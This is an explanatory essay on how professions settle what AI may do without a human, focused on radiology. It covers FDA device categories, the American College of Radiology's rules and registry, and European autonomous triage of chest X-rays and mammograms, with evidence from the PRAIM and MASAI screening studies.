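# How Professions Decide What AI May Do Without Them: Radiology, Pathology, Law and Aviation

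## What a profession's jurisdiction is and how a machine can enter it

A profession is an occupation whose members apply specialised knowledge to other people's problems and, in most countries, need a licence to do so. Radiologists (doctors who interpret medical images), pathologists (doctors who diagnose disease from tissue and cells), lawyers and airline pilots all fit this definition, and law and custom reserve certain decisions to them. Artificial intelligence can now do parts of their work, so practitioners, regulators, employers and software makers in each field have had to settle which parts a machine may do and whether a licensed person must look at the result before it takes effect.

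### Claims and settlements

Occupations took work from one another long before AI. The standard account of how they do it is the sociologist Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988). Abbott called the link between a profession and its work "jurisdiction". (Lawyers use the word differently, for the territory of a court or state.) A profession with jurisdiction over a problem controls who may classify it, reason about it and act on it. In medicine, these are roughly diagnosis, judgement and treatment. Since one profession's gain is often another's loss, Abbott treated the professions as a single system, in which a new technology or competitor can unsettle the division of work.

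Professions claim jurisdiction in three arenas. In law, legislatures and courts can grant an exclusive right and punish those who violate it. In public opinion, people come to believe that certain kinds of problems belong to certain kinds of experts, and Abbott thought that in the United States this belief lets a profession win legal protection. In the workplace, people simply do the work, and who does it can depend on who is available. Physician assistants, for example, do some of a doctor's work without a doctor's full training. *Developing and integrating physician assistants/associates in UK hospital teams*, a review of experience with them, found that they often take on a broader role out of necessity in rural or short-staffed settings.

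A profession's jurisdiction can differ from one arena to another. Between 1937 and 1944 American lawyers reached national agreements with collection agencies, insurance adjusters, insurance agents, broadcasters, trust companies, estate agents and accountants, and generally regarded these treaties as their chief achievement in dealing with other professions. Abbott paid them little attention in an earlier article, *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986), where he wrote that they "had little to do with workplace reality". Members of the other professions had ignored the earlier state-level agreements, so the lawyers of New York and Pennsylvania had to keep renegotiating with the bankers. A published rule about AI deserves the same suspicion until somebody has checked what people do at work.

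Few professions keep a contested problem entirely to themselves. Abbott distinguished five limited settlements besides full control. *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries* (Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues, 2011) used his scheme to review 124 publications on prescribing medicines, and three of the examples below come from that review.

- *Full control*: one profession alone decides and acts. Doctors traditionally held prescribing on these terms.
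- *Subordination*: the established profession keeps control and others work under it. English solicitors ran their offices with managing clerks, about five to each solicitor in 1939 by one count.
- *Division of labour*: two professions hold separate parts of a task, and each depends on the other. In "supplementary prescribing" a doctor makes the diagnosis, and a nurse or pharmacist then prescribes in consultation with the doctor.
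- *Intellectual jurisdiction*: one group controls the knowledge but lets others practise. A team, usually of doctors, pharmacists and nurses, writes instructions for supplying a named medicine in a defined situation, and a nurse applies them to each patient who fits.
- *Advisory control*: a profession may interpret or soften what another does, without taking over the decision. A hospital chaplain helps a family make sense of a surgeon's advice.
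- *Division by client*: different groups serve different customers. Large New York law firms specialised in big business and could shed awkward work such as railroad negligence claims.

The prescribing review also shows that professions can reach different settlements over the same task. By 2011 seven of the countries it covered had given nurses some right to prescribe. Nurses prescribed independently in some of these countries and only under strict conditions and a doctor's supervision in others, though the medicines were much the same everywhere. Kroezen and colleagues tentatively suggested that reforms aimed at efficiency had tended to give nurses wider rights.

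*The system of professions*, a review of Abbott's book for librarians and other information workers, concludes that his theory can indicate where a contest will break out but not who will win, because it has many variables and no formula for weighing them.

### Arguing for the boundary

Thomas Gieryn's *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983) named one way experts argue for their claims. Boundary-work is the effort of experts to describe their field in a way that excludes a rival. Gieryn's first case was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who wanted public money and authority for science but faced the intellectual authority of the Church and the practical success of engineers who had never studied science. Science can be described as empirical or theoretical, pure or applied, and Gieryn argued that scientists choose the description that best excludes their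 current competitor. Even when the description is true, there is reason to ask why an expert stresses one truth about the job and leaves out another.

When image-reading software began to improve, *Artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, an article by radiologists, argued that machines would not replace them because their practice is "much more than the simple interpretation of images". It listed communication, patients' values, quality assurance, teaching and policy-making as other parts of the work. *Nothing new under the sun* (Avnoon and Oliver, 2023) studied such statements as a powerful specialty's effort to keep its jurisdiction while accepting the technology. *How Professionals Adapt to Artificial Intelligence* (Faulconbridge, Sarwar and Spring, 2025) describes accountants and lawyers doing boundary-work to protect their interests and resources as their firms adopt AI. People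 whose work requires no licence also draw such boundaries. Of the 14 academic peer reviewers in *Beyond Detection* (2026), 13 set themselves much the same rule, that AI may polish the prose or check for false references but the human reviewer judges the paper.

### How a machine gets in

When a machine competes for a profession's work, the claimants are the company that sells it and the hospital, law firm or airline that hopes to save money with it. The machine itself holds no licence and loses no income if it fails. This fits Abbott's theory better than one might expect, because Abbott also found organisations competing with professions. He studied lawyers' complaints about unqualified practice in England from 1870 to 1940 and in two American states from 1910 to 1950. The English lawyers' chief competitor was the state, and the American lawyers' chief competitors were corporations.

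A machine can enter a profession's jurisdiction most easily as an assistant. In *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy*, Baeza, Hindmarsh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 staff at five English cancer centres about software that outlines healthy organs on a scan so that the radiation beam can avoid them. Staff used to draw these outlines by hand, on up to a hundred image slices per patient. One clinical scientist estimated that this took between half an hour and two hours, and that the software takes five to ten minutes. An oncologist (a cancer doctor) estimated that about three quarters of the software's outlines needed no change, a quarter needed adjusting, and about 2 per cent were so wrong that staff had to start again. An oncologist still approves every outline. Baeza and colleagues call this a "partial discard", in which the profession hands over the tedious first draft but keeps its authority.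 They found no resistance at any of the five centres.

That enthusiasm is good evidence about jurisdiction but poor evidence about safety, because the interviewees were describing their own work and nobody in the study measured how many bad outlines they missed. Describing the software's blunders also served their interests, since a tool that makes obvious mistakes needs an expert to supervise it. Radiographers, the technical staff who work with the scans, had earlier taken over drafting the outlines of some organs from oncologists on the same terms, so the software was given a subordinate role that already existed.

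Doctors are less receptive to software that offers a diagnosis. In *The AI of the beholder*, Scarbrough, Chen and Patriotta (2025) found that the radiologists they studied saw AI as an antagonist that interfered with their role and challenged their jurisdiction, while healthcare leaders welcomed it. Baeza and colleagues attribute doctors' different reactions to the kind of output the software produces. An oncologist can quickly see whether a line follows the edge of a bladder, but a diagnosis that conflicts with the doctor's own and comes without adequate reasons is harder to check or treat as a junior's draft.

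A machine can also enter a profession's jurisdiction without going through the profession, when clients take their business elsewhere. In 1892 the president of the Law Society, the English solicitors' body, complained that the commercial legal business of the City of London had practically left the High Court. Merchants tired of delay and expense were taking their disputes to arbitrators of their own choosing. Abbott found little sign of a fight over this work. Similarly, people now put legal and medical questions to chatbots. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) lists legal and medical advice among the practices that lay users and AI agents now initiate for themselves. Legal restrictions slow this loss of clients. *Transformative Impact of the Internet on the Boundaries for the Physician Profession* observes that people who could judge their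 illness as well as a doctor would not need one unless they required a prescription.

### The instruments

Practitioner bodies, the organisations that speak for or govern a profession, have eight main ways to hold a line or to move it.

| Instrument | How it affects what a machine may do | Who gives it force |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing law | Reserves a task to people on a register and penalises others who perform it | Legislatures, courts, licensing boards |
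| Ethics rules | Oblige licence-holders to understand, check and supervise what they use | Bodies with power to discipline |
| Practice standards | Describe competent work, including who must look at what | Nobody, until a regulator, court or employer adopts them |
| Accreditation | Sets conditions that a hospital, laboratory or school must meet | The accrediting body, if payers or regulators insist on its approval |
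| Advice to regulators | Supplies evidence and objections when a regulator weighs a new system | The regulator |
| Payment rules | Pay for a service only when a qualified person performs it | Insurers and public health systems |
| Liability | Decides who pays when the result is wrong | Courts, legislatures and, in practice, insurers |
| Labour contracts | Commit an employer to staffing levels or duties | The union and the employer jointly |

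Licensing law is the bluntest of these, and most of it predates AI. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a study that draws largely on Australian law, notes that many professional statutes place a duty on a registered natural person and allow a firm to deliver the service only through such a person. An AI system that drafts or advises is neither a registered person nor a firm acting through one, so it falls outside the scheme. The study proposes making a registered individual answerable for the system and extending the profession's insurance and disciplinary rules to its work.

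Ethics rules instead govern the person using the machine. The American Bar Association's Model Rules require lawyers to be competent, and an official comment extends this to "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology". The rules also make partners and supervising lawyers responsible for the conduct of junior lawyers and non-lawyer assistants. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that several state bars have since issued opinions requiring lawyers to understand, to a reasonable degree, how generative AI works and how readily it makes things up. These rules and opinions hold the lawyer who relies on AI responsible for its mistakes, but they don't bar AI from any task.

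Liability can keep a professional checking every case for fear of a lawsuit, but it can also push that professional towards the machine once the machine is better and cheap, because professionals have a duty to do what a competent colleague would do. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes the resulting bind, in which the law requires a person to use a system and then holds the same person responsible for the outcome. Suing the manufacturer does not always solve this problem. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive covers software and AI as products, but according to *The Institutional Window* (2026) it does not cover negligent professional services, which stay under national law.

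Practitioner bodies differ in how many of these instruments they hold themselves. A licensing board, or a bar association to which the state has delegated discipline, can end a career. A learned college or specialist society usually cannot. It publishes standards, gives evidence to regulators and lobbies, but its standards bind only when a body with the power to enforce them adopts them. The American Bar Association, though prominent, belongs to this second group, because its Model Rules govern lawyers only once their own state has adopted them. A union falls between the two, since it can bind an employer by contract but cannot bind the authority that writes the safety rules. All of these bodies know things about the work that outsiders do not, and the people they speak for also stand to lose money if the work goes elsewhere. Their arguments may still be right, which is a reason to examine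 their evidence before their motives.

### Four steps from advice to autonomy

Most settlements for a machine depend on whether a qualified person examines the case before the output takes effect. Four steps cover the range of arrangements.

1. AI advises. A human does the work and may use the machine's output or ignore it.
2. AI drafts and a human signs each case. The signature, or sign-off, comes from a named, licensed person who answers for the result.
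3. AI decides a defined subset alone, and everything outside the subset goes to a human.
4. AI decides all cases under system-level monitoring. People watch error rates and warning signals across many cases, and can correct or stop the system, but they do not review each case.

Suppose a clinic receives 200 chest X-rays a day. At the first step, a radiologist reads all 200 and writes the reports, while the software marks anything it rates suspicious. At the second, the software drafts all 200 reports, and the radiologist opens each image, corrects the draft if necessary and signs it. At the third, the software closes the 80 images it rates as clearly normal, which is known as autonomous triage, and the radiologist reads the other 120. At the fourth, all 200 reports go out unread, and the radiologist later reads a sample and follows up patients who come back ill. The AI is autonomous in the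 strict sense when no qualified human has examined the case first, which applies to the 80 images at the third step and all 200 at the fourth.

Each step describes a working arrangement, and the same program could run at any of the four. The steps correspond loosely to Abbott's settlements. The second is subordination. The third resembles division by client, with easy and hard images in place of rich and poor customers. The fourth leaves radiologists with at most intellectual jurisdiction, and only if they, rather than the vendor, decide what counts as normal and when to switch the system off.

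Suppose that one in 400 of the images the software rates clearly normal shows disease. At the second step, a radiologist sees that patient's image and may catch the error or approve the draft report anyway. How much protection the radiologist's signature gives depends on the strength of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against the evidence. At the third step, the clinic closes 80 "normal" images a day without a doctor seeing the reports, so on average it sends a sick patient home with a clean report every five days. At the fourth step, the safeguard is a radiologist who re-reads a sample of these images. If the sample is 20 images a week, the radiologist will find an error of this kind about once every 20 weeks, and will need to find several before it is clear whether the rate has risen.

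## Radiology in the United States: AI assists, a physician reads

American radiology has not adopted autonomous AI. Software may flag a suspicious image or, in research studies, draft the report, but a physician reads the image before the report goes out. Radiologists' organisations first defended this arrangement by asking the regulator to wait, and now do so mainly by writing rules for how hospitals use AI.

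### The 2020 letter

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices, including software, companies may sell in the United States. In February 2020 it held a two-day workshop on AI in imaging. The event notice, *Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Radiological Imaging*, listed devices that automate the diagnostic workflow among the topics. Some of the researchers and developers who spoke suggested how the agency might authorise AI to interpret images without a radiologist.

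The American College of Radiology (ACR), the main professional association of American radiologists, and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), an international society for medical imaging, objected to autonomous AI in a joint letter on 30 June. Their chairs, Howard Fleishon of the ACR and Bruce Haffty of the RSNA, signed it. According to Ridley in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, they used the term to mean software that identifies normal examinations or rules out critical diseases. This includes autonomous triage, which has since reached Europe.

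Fleishon and Haffty argued that software replacing a physician must be as safe and effective as that physician. A safe reading accounts for the patient's circumstances and includes secondary findings, meaning disease that nobody had asked about. A program could correctly rule out a collapsed lung, for example, but miss a tumour in the same image. They also cited published research in which algorithms often performed poorly across varied groups of patients. Hospitals use many different scanners and settings, and nobody had a way to ensure that an algorithm stayed accurate over the years. They wrote that the necessary level of safety was "a long way off".

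The chairs asked the FDA to wait until supervised AI was in wider use and its safety and benefits were documented. *Radiologists to FDA* (Oakes, 2020) lists further conditions. Companies should test their software on images from many sites and state on the label which equipment it suits, and the FDA should keep checking performance after sale. The chairs doubted that the FDA could ensure the safety of software that keeps learning after deployment unless an expert physician oversaw "each use".

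Equal safety is a fair test, and a company could try to pass it with data. The request to wait for "wider use" was harder to satisfy, because it had no obvious end point and radiologists help decide how widely hospitals use the software.

The chairs did welcome one kind of autonomy. A scan taken after an accident may also show emphysema, fatty liver or weak bones. Radiologists often notice these conditions but record them deep in the report, and the conditions never reach the patient's list of medical problems. Fleishon and Haffty wanted AI to detect and measure such disease and send the result straight to the patient's care team, which they said could save lives. Radiologists would lose very little paid work, because they would still read the scan for the injury.

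### How "intended use" keeps a physician in place

Most radiology AI reaches the American market through 510(k) clearance, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices this way in 2025. Software that looks for disease usually falls into one of four categories.

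| FDA category | What the software does | What it leaves to the physician |
|---|---|---|
| Triage (CADt) | Moves a suspected emergency up the queue and sends an alert | Reading every image, flagged or not |
| Detection (CADe) | Marks places that may be abnormal | Deciding what each mark means and searching the rest of the image |
| Diagnosis (CADx) | Scores a suspicious finding that the physician has selected | Finding it in the first place, and making the diagnosis |
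| Detection and diagnosis (CADe/x) | Marks suspicious places and scores them | Making the diagnosis |

Each device has an "intended use", the purpose for which the FDA has assessed it and the company may sell it. Suppose a triage program misses a haemorrhage on a brain scan. The scan stays in the queue, and a radiologist reads it when its turn comes. If the hospital closed every scan the program had not flagged, it would send the patient home after the same mistake. The program would be identical in both cases, but only the first way of using it would match its intended use.

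The required evidence also depends on a physician being present. For the categories that involve detection or diagnosis, companies must show "improved reader performance". The ACR explained to its members that the FDA commonly recommends a study in which many doctors read many cases with and without the software. Software that works alone has no reader whose performance it could improve, so its maker would probably need a new category with different tests.

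As of early December 2026, there was no public report of the FDA authorising any AI to read radiology images alone. The agency has cleared new technology under existing device categories. In September it cleared a chest X-ray product from DeepHealth that uses a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes the product as a detection device, which finds and locates suspected abnormalities.

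A device's intended use restricts the company that sells it more than it restricts the doctor, who may use the device "off-label", for a purpose the FDA has not assessed. A hospital that closed scans the AI had not flagged, without having a doctor read them, would therefore face more legal risk from licensing law and malpractice suits than from the FDA's categories.

### From refusal to rules

By 2024 radiology societies from several countries had issued a joint statement that discussed how to assess tools for "possible autonomous function", as AuntMinnieEurope reported in *Global societies issue statement on use of radiology AI*. The ACR meanwhile addressed the AI that its members already had. In May 2026 its council approved a practice parameter, the college's term for a practice standard, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). The ACR announced that, under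 this standard, an imaging facility should set up a group to govern its AI, keep an inventory of every tool, test each one locally before relying on it, monitor its performance and define "stop rules" for when things go wrong.

The preamble describes the parameter as an educational tool and warns against treating it as a legal standard of care. A draft on the ACR's website cites a case in which this limit worked against the profession. Two Iowa medical groups had sued the state's nursing board, and in 2013 the Iowa Supreme Court refused to find that an ACR standard on fluoroscopy, a form of live X-ray, set a national rule about who may perform it. The draft also cites an Arizona judge who considered such documents useful for deciding what care a doctor owes. A court may therefore consult the AI parameter but does not have to follow it.

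Accreditation could give these recommendations more force if insurers or regulators come to require it. On 1 December 2026 the college launched a programme to assess facilities on much the same points, beginning with ten pilot sites in early 2027. According to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026), the programme will also cover some AI that the FDA does not regulate as a medical device. For now, the college presents accreditation as a way for facilities to demonstrate their commitment.

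The ACR has also built a registry, Assess-AI, which partly addresses the 2020 complaint that nobody could track an algorithm over time. It collects the software's outputs from participating hospitals and compares them with radiologists' final reports. The hospital removes the patient's identity from each report, and a language model then extracts the radiologist's finding. Each hospital can then see how often its software and its radiologists disagree, and how that compares with other sites using AI for the same purpose. The registry covers a dozen uses, including brain haemorrhage, collapsed lung and bone age.

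This method catches some errors but misses those that the software and the radiologist share. If the software finds no haemorrhage and the radiologist reports one, the registry records a disagreement, and the hospital can look up the case. If the software misses the haemorrhage and the radiologist, reassured, misses it too, the registry records agreement. In comments to the FDA, the ACR (2025) called the final report the "primary clinical reference standard" and acknowledged that fatigue and automation bias affect how often doctors override AI. It recommended expert review of the disagreements, but this would not uncover a shared mistake. The college plans to connect the registry to patients' health records, which should reveal some of these mistakes. Until then, the software cannot appear more accurate than the radiologists, because its accuracy is measured against their reports.

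### The "qualified end-user"

The American College of Radiology's *Model Legislative Language* (2024), a draft bill, would reserve imaging AI for a "qualified end-user", a licensed physician who can interpret the images "without the aid of the imaging AI device" and has training in the device, including how to judge whether its output is valid. The bill would require this physician to review all relevant output before anyone makes a decision about the patient's care. The physician would also have to be free to overrule the software without pressure from the employer, and the hospital would have to record how often the physician does so.

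The definition makes sense for safety because radiology software rarely fails in an obvious way. When it misses a tumour, its result still looks reliable, and a user who cannot read the image has no way to notice the error.

The definition is also an effective way for radiologists to keep control of their work. A hospital can save money with AI by having radiologists work faster or by giving the work to people with less training who rely on the software. The bill rules out the second option, however accurate the software becomes. A nurse at a rural clinic could not use a program to check an X-ray for a fracture, even if the program outperformed most radiologists and the nearest radiologist was hours away. Autonomous triage would also be unlawful. An alternative version of the bill covers all medical AI and requires a physician who could perform "the same" procedure unaided. Under that version,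 a family doctor could use software that reads eye scans only if the doctor could already read them unaided.

The draft parameter on the ACR's website is slightly broader because it uses "licensed practitioner" instead of "licensed physician". In some states, that might include nurse practitioners or physician assistants, but only those able to read the image alone.

The safety reason is strongest when a radiologist can check the output by eye, as with a fracture. It is weaker for measurements and predictions. The ACR itself told the FDA that radiologists cannot simply validate some quantitative results, or could do so only with more effort than is feasible in daily practice. It added that a risk score may prove right or wrong only after doctors have followed the patient over time. Being able to read the scan unaided does not help a radiologist much in checking such a score. Tracking the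 software's results across many patients would be a better check.

### A petition to skip FDA review

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, an Australian radiology AI company, petitioned the FDA to let companies with at least one clearance in the four categories sell further products of these kinds without a new 510(k) review. For a triage product, the earlier clearance would have to be for triage. In exchange, companies would monitor their products after sale and supply them only to sites that trained their users. Harrison.ai also adopted the idea of a qualified end-user able to interpret images unaided. Its proposal would reduce the FDA's review before sale without changing the physician's review of each case.

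In ACR's *Radiology Societies Urge HHS to Reject Proposed Deregulation of Specific AI Software* (2021), the ACR, RSNA and SIIM all called for the rejection of a similar proposal. RSNA (2026) opposed the new petition outright, arguing that failures in radiology AI "may be silent" and that a company's success with one product proves little about its next. But the ACR (2026) listed conditions for the FDA to impose if it granted the petition, without asking the agency to refuse it. For instance, the ACR said that clearance for a program that reads flat chest X-rays should not exempt one that reads three-dimensional chest scans, nor should clearance for a single-task program exempt a general-purpose foundation model.

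The ACR's comments mixed concern for patients with concern for its members. Radiologists feared that hospitals and doctors would have to take over the checking of devices from the FDA, with no dedicated payment for the work. They also worried about their liability, and the ACR warned that the change could complicate the billing codes through which insurers pay for new services. The ACR wanted manufacturers to sell exempted devices only to sites that had joined an independent national registry, and gave its own Assess-AI as an example. The case for a registry is sound, because the FDA's existing database relies on complaints, and a radiologist who disagrees with the software usually writes the report without filing one. But the requirement could also have made the ACR a gatekeeper for the devices it was commenting on.

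The ACR also suggested that the FDA might test only the software's own accuracy, and stop asking for proof that it improves the reader's performance, if use of these devices were limited to physicians who can read images unaided. This would make clearance cheaper, but it would also remove the one test of whether doctors do better with the software than without it. Even an accurate program can mislead a doctor who trusts it when it is wrong.

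The FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026. It said that over several years it had put every application under one product code on hold, each time partly because of deficient performance testing or results, even though many of the companies already had clearance for a similar device. The agency also rejected the petition's claim that radiologists readily detect changes that make a device less safe. Carey reports that the FDA pointed out that a doctor often does not know the correct answer when the software gives its result. After a screening mammogram, it may take a biopsy to show whether the software marked a cancer or raised a false alarm. The same problem limits how much protection any qualified end-user can offer.

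Harrison.ai's *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* (2026) took the universal holds as a sign that the FDA's demands for evidence needed a closer look. The holds could result from weak applications or from tests that suit the technology badly. In its broader case about capacity, the company cited a projected shortage of up to 42,000 American radiologists by 2033 and estimated that AI assists with only about 1 per cent of diagnostic radiology tasks in the country. It said doctors elsewhere already use tools that check a chest X-ray for more than a hundred findings, while its own nine American clearances cover 13. These are a vendor's figures, but a study by the Neiman Health Policy Institute also found that waiting times for the interpretation of outpatient images more than doubled between 2014 and 2023, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That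 Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026).

### Software that drafts the whole report

The newest products examine an entire X-ray and draft the report for a radiologist to correct. *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) describes two that had received the FDA's "breakthrough" designation by June 2026, one from Cognita and one from Aidoc. The designation for Aidoc's product, First Read, covers four life-threatening findings. Harrison.ai announced a designation for another product in November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation gives a company regular contact with the agency and faster review, but does not permit the company to sell the product. As of June, the FDA had authorised none of these tools, and radiology practices were using them only in research studies that an ethics board had approved.

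Cognita's chief executive, Louis Blankemeier, told Palmer that with such a tool the radiologist goes from dictating the report to "QA-ing, making edits, and reviewing statements". Cognita belongs to Radiology Partners, a large radiology practice, so the practice both employs radiologists and sells the software. Blankemeier thinks the software will add capacity and catch rare findings that single-purpose tools don't cover. The software is hard to test because a draft can contain any of thousands of findings, each with a location, a severity and a comparison with earlier images. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiology professor who has evaluated more than ten such models, found them generally weak at measuring and locating abnormalities, and some still invent findings.

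Hall (2026) reports in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* that Cognita's owners claim an 18 per cent gain in efficiency, based on preliminary internal data. If that means 18 per cent more X-rays in the same time, a hundred hours of reading would take about 85. In the clinic imagined earlier, autonomous triage took 80 of 200 images off the radiologist's list. The difference explains the commercial appeal of autonomy, since having to check every draft limits how much time a doctor can save. Even so, none of the executives Palmer quotes proposed sending reports out unsigned. Aidoc's chief executive, Elad Walach, argued that drafts that radiologists don't trust, or that cover only simple cases, bring no benefit.

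Hospital managers may also give the drafts to clinicians outside radiology. Hartford HealthCare planned to try First Read in its emergency departments and intensive care units in the summer of 2026. Barry Stein, a radiologist and its chief clinical innovation officer, expected the biggest immediate effect there, among clinicians "probably the most comfortable looking at X-rays already". An emergency doctor who has a draft has less reason to wait for the radiologist before treating the patient. The radiologist would still sign the report and keep legal jurisdiction, but would lose some jurisdiction in practice.

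## Radiology in Europe: AI that reports normal images alone

In the European Union, companies may already sell software that reports some medical images without a radiologist seeing them. Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, has had this permission for chest X-rays since 2022, and Vara, a Berlin company, has had it for screening mammograms since September 2026. Permission to sell the software does not automatically allow clinics to use it this way. More than half of Germany's breast screening programme uses Vara's software, but two doctors must still read every mammogram.

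### ChestLink's slow start

Medical devices need a CE mark to be sold in the EU. For riskier devices, the maker must first satisfy a notified body, a certification organisation authorised by a national government. Oxipit obtained the mark for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays that show no abnormality. FDAnews' *Oxipit Obtains CE Mark for Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application* (2022) gives the company's estimate that the software could automate up to 40 per cent of daily reporting. According to Startup Reporter's *ChestLink AI Will See You Now*, the software looks for common diseases and subtle signs such as lung nodules, and leaves the X-ray to a radiologist if it cannot rule everything out. Before certification, Oxipit had run it on more than 500,000 X-rays at pilot sites in six countries, with radiologists supervising.

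Buyers have been more cautious than the certifier. In February 2025 the diagnostics company Unilabs chose Oxipit's software for chest X-rays across its European network, according to Sorainen, the law firm that advised Oxipit on the deal. But in June 2025, three years after the CE mark, Oxipit (2025) announced a Norwegian pilot to evaluate ChestLink. A medical centre in Cyprus then compared three vendors on more than 700 cases and picked Oxipit for detection, triage and what Oxipit (2026) called "semi-autonomous pre-populated reports". These are drafts for a radiologist, so the software needs no autonomy to produce them. Sectra, a medical imaging company, has since bought Oxipit, and AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit* describes ChestLink as the flagship product.

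### Two readers for every mammogram

Autonomous AI has a stronger commercial case in breast screening, because the work is repetitive and almost all the images are normal. Germany invites women aged 50 to 69 every two years, and since July 2024 women up to 75 can also take part. At least two doctors read each mammogram independently, according to the Federal Office for Radiation Protection's *Überprüfung der Brustkrebsfrüherkennung mittels Röntgenmammographie* (2025). If either sees something suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist in a "consensus conference", which decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. In 2021 the programme recalled 4.2 per cent of women and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000.

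A second reader catches many cancers that a single reader would miss. Weigel, Hense and colleagues (2024), in *Breast cancer screening with digital breast tomosynthesis*, looked at 306 cancers that German screening had found with ordinary digital mammography. One of the two readers had missed 68 of them, or 22 per cent. Any software that takes over a reading has to make up for the loss of that reader.

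### Vara's three roles

Vara's software began as an aid to radiologists. It tags the images it rates as clearly normal and has a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. The radiologist first reads the image without help. If the radiologist calls it normal but the software rates it as highly suspicious, an alert appears with the area marked, and the radiologist can accept or reject the suggestion.

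On 15 October 2025 Vara received a certificate that gives its software a larger role, as an independent second reader. The software can replace the second radiologist, while one human still reads every image. Vara (2025) argued that many clinics, particularly those examining women with symptoms, cannot afford a second human reading. QuaMaDi, a German scheme for breast diagnosis outside the national programme, had already allowed AI to do the second reading from July 2025, according to the health insurer AOK (2025).

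Vara announced the certificate for autonomous triage on 2 September 2026, according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026). It covers organised screening only, so the software may not close the case of a woman who has found a lump. Ridley's *Radiologists and AI* describes a 2022 study in which Vara and two hospitals had already tested the idea on nearly 1.2 million past mammograms. The AI settled the cases it classified as normal with high confidence and referred the others to a radiologist.

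Autonomous triage works as follows.

1. The software examines the woman's four images, with her earlier ones if available, and gives the examination a score between 0 (least suspicious) and 1 (most suspicious).
2. If the score falls below a threshold, the software reports the examination as normal and no radiologist reads it. The threshold depends on the site. In Vara's large German study, the company had set it so that about 60 per cent of examinations would count as normal.
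3. Every other examination goes to at least one radiologist.
4. A monitoring system called ATMON follows each site. It tracks changes in the X-ray equipment, daily performance signals, and the rates of cancer detection and recall.
5. If those signals leave their set limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists.

With a higher threshold, the AI would report more examinations alone and miss more cancers. Vara compares the arrangement to an autopilot that handles the long, stable stretches of a flight and signals when the pilot should take over.

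ATMON addresses the problem that software can become less accurate when a clinic buys a new machine or a programme invites younger women. It should detect a new machine at once, but it will be much slower to detect a modest rise in missed cancers. A typical site in Vara's study screened about 24,000 women a year and would find about 150 cancers. Chance alone can move that number by about 24 in either direction, so a site could miss ten more cancers a year without a clear change in its detection rate. A woman whose cancer the software missed may learn of it only when she develops symptoms or returns for screening two years later.

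### What PRAIM tested

Vara cites one study above all in support of its certificates. In PRAIM, published as Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, 119 radiologists at 12 German sites screened women between July 2021 and February 2023. Reports give two different totals for the study, and both are correct. The sites screened 463,094 women, and the researchers excluded 1,276, mostly because the process had been cancelled or left unfinished, which left 461,818 for analysis. (The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reported that the smaller figure is missing from the paper, but it is there.)

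Two radiologists read every examination, and each chose case by case whether to open it in Vara's viewer. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of them did. Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8 per cent). Recall rates were about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group.

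These figures are adjusted. Some radiologists preferred to use the AI viewer for images it had tagged normal and their usual viewer for the rest, which left more cancers in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues therefore weighted the data to compare examinations with similar readers and similar AI ratings. Before weighting, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and recalls were higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. The correction is reasonable, and the result held under several other methods of analysis. But both the size of the benefit and the finding that recalls did not rise depend on a statistical model.

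Much of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that may never become dangerous. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was small and could be due to chance. Vara also had a stake in the result. The company funded the study, according to MedTech Dive, and its chief technology officer, Stefan Bunk, was a joint first author.

### What MASAI tested

The Swedish MASAI trial assigned women at random, so radiologists could not choose their cases. It recruited the women between April 2021 and December 2022, according to DocCheck, a German website for health professionals. The AI sorted the examinations by risk and sent each one to one radiologist or two. In an early analysis, screening with AI detected about 20 per cent more cancers, while recalls rose from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent.

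Gommers and colleagues published the full results for about 106,000 women in *The Lancet* in January 2026, under the title *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings in women who were told their last mammogram was normal. Counting them is the best available test of what a screening method misses, and PRAIM has yet to report its count. Interval cancers were 12 per cent less common with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent with standard double reading. Earlier results had shown that AI cut radiologists' reading by 44 per cent, according to a January 2026 report by the news site ecancer.

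MASAI is good evidence that one radiologist can replace two on low-risk images if AI does the sorting. But a human still read every image in both MASAI and PRAIM.

| Arrangement | Radiologists who read an image the AI rates normal | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Two | PRAIM: large, not randomised |
| AI sorts for one reader or two | One | MASAI: randomised, with interval cancers |
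| AI as second reader | One | ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study: 4 per cent more cancers, 4 per cent fewer recalls |
| Autonomous triage | None | Mostly simulations on examinations that humans had read |

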